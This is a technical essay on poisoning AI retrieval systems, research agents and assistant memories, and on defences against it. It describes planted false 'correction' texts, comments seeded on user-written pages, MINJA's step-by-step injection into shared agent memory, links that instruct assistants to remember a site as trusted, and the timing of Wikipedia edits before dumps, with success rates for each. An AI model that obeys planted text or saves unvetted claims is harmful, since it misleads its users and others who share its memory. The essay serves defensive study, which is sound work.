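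In one test, the attacker couldn't read the document store or query the search system or the model. The store held 2,681,468 genuine texts from the Natural Questions collection. When the attacker planted five texts per question, the attack success rate was 97%.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, repeated the attack with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The attack succeeded for 96% of the target questions on Natural Questions, 98% on HotpotQA and 86% on MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions. Without an attack, the same system answered 94%, 80% and 84% of the questions correctly.

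Millions of genuine texts gave so little protection because the planted ones had to outrank only the few relevant to the question. In the second experiment, the system retrieved five passages and the attacker planted five, so every retrieved passage could be a planted one. Souly and colleagues found something similar in training data, where the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the data.

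Getting five false texts past a competent reviewer would be hard. Planting them is easier if the system copies its documents from public sources. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, although Wikipedia's editors may undo the changes later.

### False texts written as corrections

An attacker may need to plant only one text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack for cases where the attacker can't outnumber the honest documents. The false text is written as a correction that mentions the true answer, describes it as out of date and presents the attacker's answer as current.

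A planted correction makes it less useful to have many honest documents. If five pages correctly give a novelist's birth year as 1968, and a planted text claims that older sources wrongly gave 1968, the five pages look like those older sources.

A system that accepts corrections is vulnerable to planted falsehoods because it sometimes has to favor one new document over many old ones. When a company appoints a new head, for example, the first article to report it contradicts all the older ones that name the previous head. If the operator tells the model to prefer passages that correct earlier information, that instruction will favor a planted false correction as much as a true one.

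A false entry in PatchRAG's store would probably be even more effective. Each entry already contains the question, so the search will find it, and the model receives the entry's answer as a correction. Someone who got a false correction past the reviewer would meet both of Zou and colleagues' conditions without any special wording.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared five attacks that each planted one text per question. In the paper's own attack, also called ToxicRAG, the planted text acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it and claims that several authorities now agree on the new one. In the paper's example, newly catalogued studio contracts supposedly show that Hugh Grant, rather than Greg Wise, played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues), uses a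 chain of invented evidence and an appeal to authority. The table shows the range of attack success rates across four models.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, limited to one text | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a model | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
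| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

A plausible explanation of why the answer had changed clearly worked better than just asserting the false answer. PoisonedRAG's texts came first in the search results more often than ToxicRAG's, but the models adopted PoisonedRAG's answers less often. The fixed CorruptRAG template had no clear advantage on MS-MARCO, so the wording of the update seems to matter a lot.

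The highest figures come from very small document stores. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the store was planted. The MS-MARCO store, with 9,139 genuine passages, is a more realistic test. Under the ToxicRAG attack, the search of that store found a planted text for only 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded for 61% to 63%. This suggests that when the search found the right planted text, the model nearly always gave the false answer.

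The ranking of the best attacks is also uncertain. ToxicRAG succeeded 88% of the time with one Llama model on Natural Questions, but only 71% in another run with apparently the same settings. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the differences between attacks are statistically significant. They used models with four to eight billion weights and tested no defences.

### Pages that anyone can write on

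These experiments assume that the attacker can add a document. On the open web, an attacker can comment on a page that AI systems already use. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested this on research agents, AI systems that run many web searches and write a report with citations.

The researchers asked three open systems (Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding a restaurant. User-written sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the systems retrieved, and Reddit alone supplied more than half of those. The systems repeatedly retrieved the same pages. OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

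For each topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that a system retrieved most often. They then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending something they had invented, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin. This let them test the attack without changing any real page.

| System | The altered page reached the agent | The report named the invented item | Share naming it when the page reached the agent |
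|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

One short comment on one page therefore affected between a fifth and over a third of the reports. The agents in this test saw only a short extract of each page. In another test, they received entire Reddit threads, with a longer false comment at the end of up to three threads per topic. The added text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved, but 18% to 31% of the reports named the invented item.

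A real attacker might be less successful. The researchers chose their target pages by watching the agents' searches, which outsiders can't do with a commercial product. A moderator might also delete the comment. All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is no longer a strong model.

The task was also easier than planting a false fact, because no page denied that the restaurant existed. When the invented item was a cryptocurrency and the altered page reached the agent, only 0% to 30% of the reports named it, so the models may be harder to mislead on some subjects. But when the researchers later tested 460 questions about medical supplements, 46 of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist. Moderators of supplement forums had already told them that people were attempting such attacks.

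Because the researchers couldn't run the attack on commercial products without posting false text on the real web, they could only count the products' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 from OpenAI's Deep Research, so commercial products probably vary a great deal in how exposed they are.

In a June 2026 case, members of r/poisonai, a Reddit group that writes misinformation for AI systems to pick up, posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after JD Vance infected him. One post gave Vance's age as 205 and cited an article written in red crayon. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary nevertheless told users that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The answer has since been corrected.

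Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the error partly to the campaign and partly to the AI combining its sources poorly. Neither account establishes how many posts it took or how many people saw the summary.

Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the group because its content "is clearly satire". That rule is reasonable for a site with human readers, who will recognize the satire. But a model might not, so an operator can't rely on the sites its model searches to remove such text.

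### Answering from each document separately

One defence is to show the model one document at a time and then combine its answers. RobustRAG works roughly this way. The model never reads the documents together, so a planted text can't give it reasons to dismiss the others.

Suppose the search returns ten documents about the novelist, and two of them are planted texts claiming that newly found records correct her birth year from 1968 to 1971. Five of the other eight give 1968, and three don't mention her birth. If the model reads all ten together, it may accept the false correction. If it reads them one at a time, it answers 1968 five times, 1971 twice and "no answer" three times, and the system chooses the most common date, 1968.

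For a less famous writer, perhaps only one of the eight honest documents gives a birth date. The vote is then two to one for 1971, though only a fifth of the documents are false. Zhang, Xin and colleagues state that RobustRAG fails when an attacker poisons more than half of the retrieved texts. In a simple vote like this one, the false documents only need to outnumber the honest ones that answer the question, and there may be very few of those.

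Retrieving more documents can help, because five planted texts can fill a list of five but make up only a quarter of a list of twenty. This protects well-known people and common subjects much better than obscure ones, since the extra places are useful only if genuine documents containing the answer fill them.

Separate answering can also block true corrections. If six old pages have copied the wrong date and the operator adds one document with the correct date, the wrong date wins by six votes to one. The operator would have to remove the six pages from the search or give the correction more weight. The method also makes it harder to answer questions that need two documents, such as how old the novelist was when her first book appeared, and it requires about one model call per document.

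Zhang, Xin and colleagues tried to turn RobustRAG into a detector by flagging any text that produced the wrong answer on its own. Against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the detector missed 6% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged 40% of the honest ones it checked. This is a reason not to delete documents based only on the answer each one produces on its own, though the test doesn't measure how well RobustRAG's voting protects answers.

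### Choosing which sources to trust

An operator can also give more weight to sources it trusts more. For the less famous writer, the one honest document might be her publisher's page and the two planted texts forum posts. If the publisher's page counts three times as much as a forum post, the right date wins by three to two. A third forum post would create a tie, so the operator would also need to limit the combined weight of forum posts.

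None of the experiments above measured such a ranking. The closest evidence comes from Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, who completely blocked eight user-written sites in Co-STORM. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and another model's rating of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

Blocking therefore seems to do little harm to the answers, though the researchers warn that the ratings mostly reflect how well the model writes. They may not reflect the loss of useful first-hand advice. Blocking these sites also wouldn't have stopped Thomas Germain, who published his false claim about a hot-dog championship on his own website. A ranking system could have stopped him only by giving every unfamiliar site a low score, which would also hurt an honest novelist who publishes her birth date on her own site.

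Many systems already reorder search results by relevance, but a relevant document isn't necessarily trustworthy, because attackers write planted text to fit the question. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* reports that reordering strongly weakened earlier attacks, but that a new attack got past it with very small changes to the wording, in some cases with only one planted document.

Screening for suspicious language works poorly. Perplexity filters flag text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict, on the assumption that planted text is garbled. In tests by Zhang, Xin and colleagues on Natural Questions, such a filter missed every planted text. In the study of research agents, the planted comments were more fluent than ordinary ones, so the filter would have discarded honest comments first. A model could instead judge each user-written extract before the agent uses it. This would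 add 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, but the researchers did not measure how many planted comments it would catch.

### A separate store for corrections

PatchRAG stores its corrections separately from the ordinary documents, which helps security as well as search. A Reddit comment can't enter the correction store by itself. If only reviewers can add entries, the operator can tell the model to prioritize corrections from this store and give no special weight to claims on other pages that an answer is "out of date".

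The system itself has to label corrections, based on where it stores them. If the model recognises corrections by their wording, an attacker can pass off a web page as one by writing "verified correction" at the top. Notes that an assistant saves from a conversation don't belong in the corrections store, since nobody has reviewed them.

Each entry should include its evidence, the reviewer's name and the date, so that others can check it later. The operator should also look for conflicts before adding an entry. In the PatchRAG tests, storing both a correct and an incorrect answer lowered accuracy by 5.9 points on Natural Questions and 10.8 on HotpotQA compared with sound corrections alone. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that a growing store may need a way to reconcile contradictory entries. A sensible rule would be to keep the existing entry until a reviewer has compared the evidence for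 both, since automatically accepting the newest entry would give an attacker a reason to submit last.

No experiment here tested a priority store against an attacker. Such a store should stop planted web pages from passing as the operator's own corrections, but it also makes each false correction the operator accepts more harmful, because the model gives that correction priority over every honest page. An operator that can't review correction requests carefully would probably be safer without one.

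### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If a false text gets through anyway, the operator needs to find it among possibly millions of documents. Zhang, Xin and colleagues developed a tool called RAGOrigin to do this. It starts with a question and the wrong answer a user reported.

RAGOrigin ranks all the passages by their similarity to the question and tests them in groups, for example five at a time. It gives each group to the model and checks whether the model repeats the wrong answer. It stops once half of the tested groups have not produced that answer. If the top five passages produce it and the next five don't, the search ends after ten passages. Looking past the top five matters because another planted text might be in sixth place and would move up after the operator deleted the texts above it.

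RAGOrigin then scores each of these passages on how similar it is to the question, how well a small model can predict the question from the passage, and how likely that model is to give the wrong answer when given it. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them. A standard clustering method then splits the passages into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring one, and the tool flags the high-scoring group as poisoned.

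In the main tests, with nine attacks and five question sets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the honest passages it examined and missed almost none of the planted ones. After the researchers removed the flagged passages, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees. RAGOrigin also worked when users worded their questions differently from the attacker. These are by far the best results of any defence here, but the tool runs only after someone has received a false answer and complained about it.

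However, the complaint may be false. Zhang, Xin and colleagues assume that users report errors honestly, and RAGOrigin doesn't check the facts. Suppose a man with a fraud conviction reports a correct answer about it as an error. The passages most similar to the question and most likely to produce that answer are probably the court record and the newspaper report, so the tool could flag the documents that prove him wrong. The clustering step also always creates a high-scoring group, even if nobody has planted anything. If the operator deleted flagged passages automatically, one false report could remove the conviction from everyone's answers.

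A reviewer should therefore use evidence from outside the document store to establish that the answer is wrong before anyone runs the trace. The operator can then hide the flagged passages, ask the question again and restore any that turn out to be accurate. If a passage comes from someone else's website, the operator can't delete it at the source but can exclude the page from the model's searches.

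The same trace might help with honest mistakes, for example by finding the page that first gave the novelist's birth year as 1971. It would probably be less accurate, because a single old biography with a wrong date would stand out much less than the texts used in the tests, which attackers had written to match a particular question, usually five per question.

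## Saving corrections in an assistant's memory

Usually, no one reviews a correction before an assistant saves it to memory, whereas an operator can have someone review each correction before adding it to a document store. When a user says, "That's wrong, she was born in 1968," the model decides whether to save a note and what to write in it.

### From a remark to a note

*MindMemOS* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, describes a memory system for AI agents that handles explicit and implicit corrections differently. In an explicit correction, the user asks to change the memory itself, for example by saying, "Change your note about her birth year to 1968." The system finds the notes the request might affect and runs one more search if it hasn't found enough. It then adds a note, updates one, deletes one or changes nothing.

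An implicit correction comes up during other work. Suppose the user asks for a short biography of the novelist and replies to the draft, "No, she was 31 when her first book came out, not 28." The user hasn't mentioned memory, but the system later searches the conversation for such replies and decides how long each should apply. It doesn't save requests that concern only the current task, such as "make this shorter". If a correction applies only in certain situations, such as a preference for British spelling in letters to one publisher, the system saves it with that condition attached. It saves lasting facts and preferences for general use.

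This sorting should stop a passing remark from becoming a permanent rule, but the system doesn't check the correction against an outside source. A background process called dreaming merges duplicate notes and resolves conflicts between them. In one of the system's own test cases, an older note said, correctly, that the comic artist Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for *Rurouni Kenshin*, and a newer one said he is famous for *The Fairly OddParents*, an American cartoon. The benchmark treats the newest note as correct, so dreaming archived the true one, and the agent's false answer counted as a success. Preferring the newest note makes sense for facts that can change, such as a user's address, but not for fixed facts such as a birth date.

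Other agents have vaguer rules. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that instructions such as "save relevant or important information", which the agent OpenClaw has used, leave the model to decide what to save.

The model may also change the claim when it writes the note. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes memory systems that rewrite tentative remarks as facts, so "I think she was born in 1968" could become "She was born in 1968". It recommends that notes preserve the user's uncertainty.

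In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to such notes in 1,600 tasks, using sixteen models and two agent programs. In the first chat, a user made a dubious claim, for example that throwing belongings away is never right. A second chat then asked neutral questions that the claim might bear on. The answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it.

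The agents chose which claims to save, so they may have saved the ones they were already inclined to accept. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task. The newest models relied on such claims much less often, though saving a claim more than doubled the rate, from 16.8% to 40.8%.

### Who else reads the note

A user who plants a falsehood in a note mostly misleads themselves if only their own assistant reads it. An operator can therefore let people save personal notes with very little review, as long as it keeps those notes out of other people's answers and out of training.

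If a team or all users share the memory, the same remark changes other people's answers. The memory is then a correction channel open to everyone who shares it, usually with no reviewer. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, cites research in which poisoned entries spread more readily through shared memories than through separate ones. Operators still have good reasons to share memory. For example, once a hospital's agent has worked out which database table holds discharge dates, every doctor benefits.

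### Planting records in a shared memory

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* how an ordinary user could mislead everyone else who uses the same shared memory. Their attack, MINJA, assumes that all users' records go into one memory. The attacker can ask questions and read the answers, but can't edit the memory or change what other people type.

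The memory in these tests holds past questions and the agent's reasoning about them. For each new question, the agent retrieves the three to five most similar records and uses them as examples. In one of the medical tests, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds that A's data are now saved under B. The agent accepts this, includes it in its reasoning and looks up B. The exchange is then saved in memory.

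The attacker then asks similar questions with shorter and shorter versions of the remark. The agent retrieves its earlier records and copies their reasoning, so it keeps switching to B even after the remark has disappeared. The final record contains an innocent-looking question and reasoning with a false step. The question closely resembles what a doctor might ask about A, so the agent is likely to retrieve the record when a doctor asks about A.

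The remark is a false correction, and the agent never checks whether anyone moved the data. Dong and colleagues tested three agents, which handled medical records, online shopping and general-knowledge questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended record, and the attack succeeded on 76.8% of other users' later questions. The success rate ranged from 57% on one hospital database, MIMIC-III, to 98.9% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o. As in the experiments on votes and knowledge editing, performance on unrelated medical and shopping tasks barely changed.

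The number of real systems exposed depends on how many share one memory among users. Dong and colleagues call this design common, but their example, ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, concerns training and doesn't let one user's assistant read another user's notes. The results therefore apply to agents with a common memory, such as one shared by a hospital's staff, and provide little evidence about chatbots that keep each person's notes separate.

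### Why a replication found much lower success

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a medical-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with one that already held six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient. The last two columns show attack success rates.

| Correct records at the start | Records retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
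|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six | 10 | 38% | 27% |

The results probably differ mainly because correct records competed with planted ones for retrieval. In the original tests, the other users' questions never mentioned the targeted patient, drug or product, so the attacker had written nearly all the records about it. In the replication, the agent retrieved three records, and the two correct ones about the patient could fill two of those places. When the agent retrieved more records, it picked up the planted ones again. With six correct records and four planted ones, an agent that retrieved ten would have read practically the whole memory.

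The attacker in the replication also made less effort, planting two to four prompts. Dong and colleagues used 15 questions for each medical or shopping target and shortened the added remark four or five times.

The two teams also used different searches. The original agents compared the meanings of questions, while Sunil and colleagues counted how many characters would have to change to turn one question into another. A planted question that includes patient B's number needs more changes, so it ranks lower. Sunil and colleagues also tested only one pair of patients and one question, while Dong and colleagues used nine pairs in each setup.

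The original paper contains similar evidence. On MIMIC-III, increasing the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100 reduced the attack success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%. But the rate stayed above 80% on the other hospital database and in the shopping test, so a full memory does not protect users reliably.

Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very hard in a real hospital, where the assistant's memory might hold millions of records. This seems too optimistic, because the assistant retrieves only records similar to the question, and a newly admitted patient may have none. As with poisoned document stores, the total amount of genuine material matters less than the amount about the attacker's subject. An operator could add a few correct records on sensitive subjects before opening a shared memory to users.

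### How long a planted note lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested how long planted text survives in five memory systems. Agents worked through sequences of 3 to 60 tasks. In the main tests, material the agent read during the first task contained one malicious instruction, for example to send a payment or recommend a particular hotel.

This is only indirect evidence about corrections, because the text came from outside material rather than from a user and consisted mostly of instructions to act. Once saved, though, it had to survive the same rewriting and searching as any other note. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna when all the tasks were of one kind, such as banking. For the last column, another model reworded the instruction to suit each memory system.

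| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved the planted text | Later tasks in which it obeyed | Obeyed, after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 86% | 20% | 30% |

Graphiti nearly always stored the planted text, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, so it often didn't return the instruction. Mem0 extracts facts from each session and lost the original instruction about 40% of the time. These differences are large enough to matter when an operator chooses a memory system.

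In longer sequences of mixed tasks, the attack weakened over time in four of the systems. In Letta it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks later, probably because Letta shows the model a core set of notes every time. When the memory already held around 50 ordinary conversations, the agents obeyed in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never in Letta. This supports the replication's finding that existing records make an attack harder.

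Planted text also multiplied, because an agent that obeyed the instruction could save a new record of having done so, and the memory system could copy the instruction into other notes. An operator that deletes only the original note may therefore leave the falsehood in place.

### Links that tell an assistant what to remember

Companies are already trying to plant notes in the private memories that AI assistants keep for their users. In February 2026, Microsoft described web pages with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with a request to summarize the page, the prompt includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

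Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a security company. The companies could make the buttons with free tools.

These figures count only attempts. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the note. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier.

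Each of these notes affects one person, but a single button can plant the same note in thousands of accounts. Keeping each user's memory separate doesn't prevent this, because the request comes from the user's own browser and looks as if the user wrote it. An operator could treat text that came from a link as the website's words and save nothing from it unless the user agrees. Microsoft advises users to check where such links lead, look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

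### Keeping memories separate

*The Price of Safety* (2026) explains that an operator can intervene when an agent saves, retrieves or acts on a note. Separating users' memories works at the retrieval stage and directly limits how far a note can spread. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with simulated users in which searching a shared store returned other users' entries. Splitting the store, filtering by owner, and checking ownership just before the model read the notes each prevented this.

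The attacker would then have to take over the victim's account or trick the victim into saving the note. But the agent couldn't use what it learned from one person to help another, so each doctor would have to teach it about the discharge table separately.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a compromise that shares reusable experience between users but keeps personal preferences separate. This protects privacy better than it prevents poisoning, because a false claim that one patient's data have moved looks like reusable experience and would probably be shared. A team that wants a shared memory could let each member's notes affect only that member until a reviewer approves them for everyone.

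### Recording where a note came from

If a note doesn't record its source, nobody can tell later whether it came from the user, a colleague or a website. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a web page contains an instruction to resume a workflow in future, and an agent saves this as the user's own habit. The paper proposes that summarising a claim should never give it more authority than its source had.

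Source labels also help true corrections take effect. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that retrieve an old claim, use it and save the result as a new note. After several rounds, these copies can make up most of what the agent retrieves and crowd out a correction. In the paper's solution, each copy keeps the label of its original source, and only one note per source can reach the model. A verified correction also blocks the older notes it replaces.

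This raised accuracy on 190 questions in four memory systems from 82.5% to 92.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% with Kimi K2.6. The old notes stay in storage, so an operator can still inspect them. But, as with a priority store for documents, a false correction labelled "verified" would exclude true notes too.

Records of who wrote each note, and when, can also expose groups of attackers. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) looks for writers who appear together and for sudden bursts of notes. Across twelve attacks, the full system raised the median share of poisoned material caught from 30% to 100%, with false alarms limited to about 8%. It suits coordinated attacks, but a single note from one account might show no such pattern. Honest colleagues who all correct the same error after a meeting could also look like a coordinated group.

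### Asking before saving

An assistant can ask the user to confirm a note before saving it. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested a reminder telling agents not to save rules from outside sources without the user's explicit consent. Agents saved far fewer planted rules from images and PDF files, but the improvement was smaller for plain text. The reminder also told agents to check before disclosing information because of a stored rule, but it made almost no difference once a planted rule was in memory.

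Mao and colleagues strongly instructed the agent not to save the user's claim. With the model MiniMax-M3 in one agent program, the agent saved the claim in 14.2% of runs, down from 22.8%. It relied on the claim in 29.3% of later answers, down from 35.3% and about the same as when it had saved nothing. Applying such an instruction to every remark would also stop the assistant from remembering useful corrections.

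*Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) delays asking for the user's approval until the agent is about to act on information from an untrusted source, and the prompt shows where the information came from. In the tests, a simulated user approved every correct value and, unless stated otherwise, 10% of the planted ones. That 10% is an assumption, and people who see many such prompts may start approving them without reading.

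Asking the user to confirm a note before saving it protects a private memory because the user has a reason to refuse a planted note. In a shared memory, an attacker will confirm their own false note, so someone else has to approve it.

### Trust scores and expiry dates

A trust score rates how believable a note is, and the system saves or retrieves only notes above a threshold. Sunil and colleagues tested a system that combined a model's judgement with other checks. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 notes that reached it, including honest ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 notes, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. Raising the threshold would not have helped, because every accepted note had a perfect score.

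*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives each writer a trust score. In simulations, honest writers ended with an average score of 0.95 and a constant poisoner with 0.05. A writer who behaved well for 100 operations and then turned bad ended at 0.25, just below the 0.3 threshold at which the system blocks writing. That writer had probably added many false notes by then. The system also lowers a writer's score for contradicting existing notes, which anyone making a true correction has to do.

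Filters that judge notes one at a time will also remove some honest ones. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on assistants' memory, set its adjustable defences to keep 85% of clean memories, losing about 15%.

An expiry date limits how long a false note can do harm. But in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, deleting old copies of outside material had no effect, because the agent had already written its own notes from that material. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant a record just before the victim asks a question. Expiry also removes true notes, including those that never go out of date, such as a birth date. Expiry dates make more sense for facts that change, such as a person's employer, and for notes that nobody has confirmed.

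### Keeping the source beside the note

Notes usually record a conclusion without the evidence, which makes a mistake hard to fix later. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with simple problems. Suppose someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. The user wrongly says the pens cost $27, and the assistant saves "the total was $55". In a later session, the user says the cost of the pens is wrong but doesn't give the right figure.

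Neither of the two main models tested ever recovered the right total when the note contained only the conclusion, but both did so 99% to 100% of the time when it contained the prices and quantities. Longer notes without the prices and quantities were no better, so the improvement came from the evidence, not the extra text.

A bad note could also be worse than an empty memory. The same two models always declined to answer when they had no note, but with the wrong total in memory, Grok 4.3 gave a wrong answer 57% of the time. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined with or without the note, but they usually repeated the wrong total when the answer form required a number.

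Kwon wrote the best notes by hand. When a weaker model wrote them, later corrections worked only 49% to 88% of the time, but with a stronger model's notes they again worked 100% of the time. The method also needs a source short enough to fit in the note. For the novelist, the assistant could save the relevant line of the birth register with its reference number. This takes up more space and stores more personal data than "born in 1968".

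Keeping the source doesn't prove that it is genuine. When Kwon added a made-up source, a small Llama model usually accepted it, while stronger models mostly did not. The saved reference number at least lets a reviewer compare the note with the register.

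## Releasing, watching and undoing corrections

An operator can limit the harm from a false correction even after a reviewer accepts it. Delaying the release gives people time to object, and releasing the change to a few users first means fewer people read the falsehood. Keeping the old answer lets the operator restore it. But true corrections have to go through the same steps, so people keep reading the old error in the meantime.

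### Why the timing of a copy matters

Reversing a change in one place does not remove it from existing copies. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem on Wikipedia and is the source of the 6.5% estimate that Zou and colleagues cite.

Wikipedia forbids automated programs from scraping its live site, so people who train models on it download a copy of the whole encyclopedia. At the time of the study, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, began a new copy of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Copying took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an article reached five hours after the start one time would probably be reached at about the same point the next time. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when an article would be copied to within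 about 30 minutes.

An edit made just before a Wikipedia page is copied goes into the copy. If editors reverse it ten minutes later, they repair only the live page, and everyone who trains on the copy still gets the falsehood. An attacker therefore has to make the edit before the page is copied, but late enough that editors don't reverse it first. Carlini and colleagues combined their predictions of copying times with 18 months of data on how quickly editors reverse edits. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour. Using cautious assumptions about the exact copying times, they estimated that well-timed false edits could get into the copies of 6.5% of English articles.

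The researchers made no edits, and their estimate ignores blocks and limits on editing, which would stop anyone from altering that many articles at once. But someone with a grudge against one novelist needs to alter only one article and can try again before the next copy is made. For other language editions, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

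One of the two remedies Carlini and colleagues proposed is for Wikimedia to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker would have to keep the falsehood on the page all day. Since editors take 2.5 hours on average to reverse vandalism, this would protect about 89.5% of articles if the attacker didn't keep putting the falsehood back.

Wikimedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply any reversals before publishing it. A day's wait would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. Wikimedia should apply only changes made by trusted editors during the hold, because an attacker could otherwise use the hold to remove true statements from the copy.

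Those percentages are based only on edits that someone eventually reversed, so they leave out any false birth date that nobody noticed. The real share caught is probably lower. Attackers can also choose quiet pages, where reversals take longer.

### What Wikimedia has changed

Wikimedia stopped making the mid-month copy in January 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). A reply to The Anome in *SQL metadata files problem* confirms that copies now start only on the 1st of the month. This gives an attacker fewer chances to plant a falsehood, but one that gets in stays in the newest copy for longer.

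Wikimedia is also moving to a new export system that uses a daily updated table of current page versions, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Carlini and colleagues' predictions may not work on those files. But the file with the current text of articles still comes from the old system, and Wikimedia's announcement of the change mentions neither a random order nor a holding period. The timing still matters to people who build training sets. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), for example, used the copies from March 2025 and kept only the latest version of each page.

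Large companies can now get the text much faster. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its customers and describes a copy updated every hour and a live stream of edits. A false edit that stays up for 40 minutes has about a two-in-three chance of getting into an hourly copy, even if nobody times it. The next copy will leave it out, but this helps only companies that replace the old text with the new copy.

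RBrounley_WMF (2020), writing for Wikimedia, used the term "phantom" for vandalism that remains in other companies' products after editors have removed it, and proposed offering a choice of feeds, from raw and immediate to slower and safer. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a later tool that scores each edit on how likely editors are to reverse it, so a customer can wait for the next version if the risk looks high.

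### How long to wait

An AI operator copies its corrections whenever it rebuilds a search index or collects text for training. If it collects training data on the first of every month, an attacker who knows this can submit a false correction the day before. The operator can make an accepted correction available for retrieval quickly, since it is easy to delete there, but use it for training only after it has stood for perhaps three months without a valid objection. Just before training, the operator should remove every correction that a reviewer has since reversed.

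Wikipedia keeps new articles out of search engines for 90 days unless an experienced editor has reviewed them. A similar review option is useful for a correction channel, because an urgent true correction, such as the removal of a false murder charge, shouldn't have to wait out a fixed delay.

A waiting period works only if someone who knows the facts, such as the novelist's publisher or the newspaper that reported a fraud conviction, learns about the change. Otherwise, perhaps nobody outside the company will know there is anything to object to.

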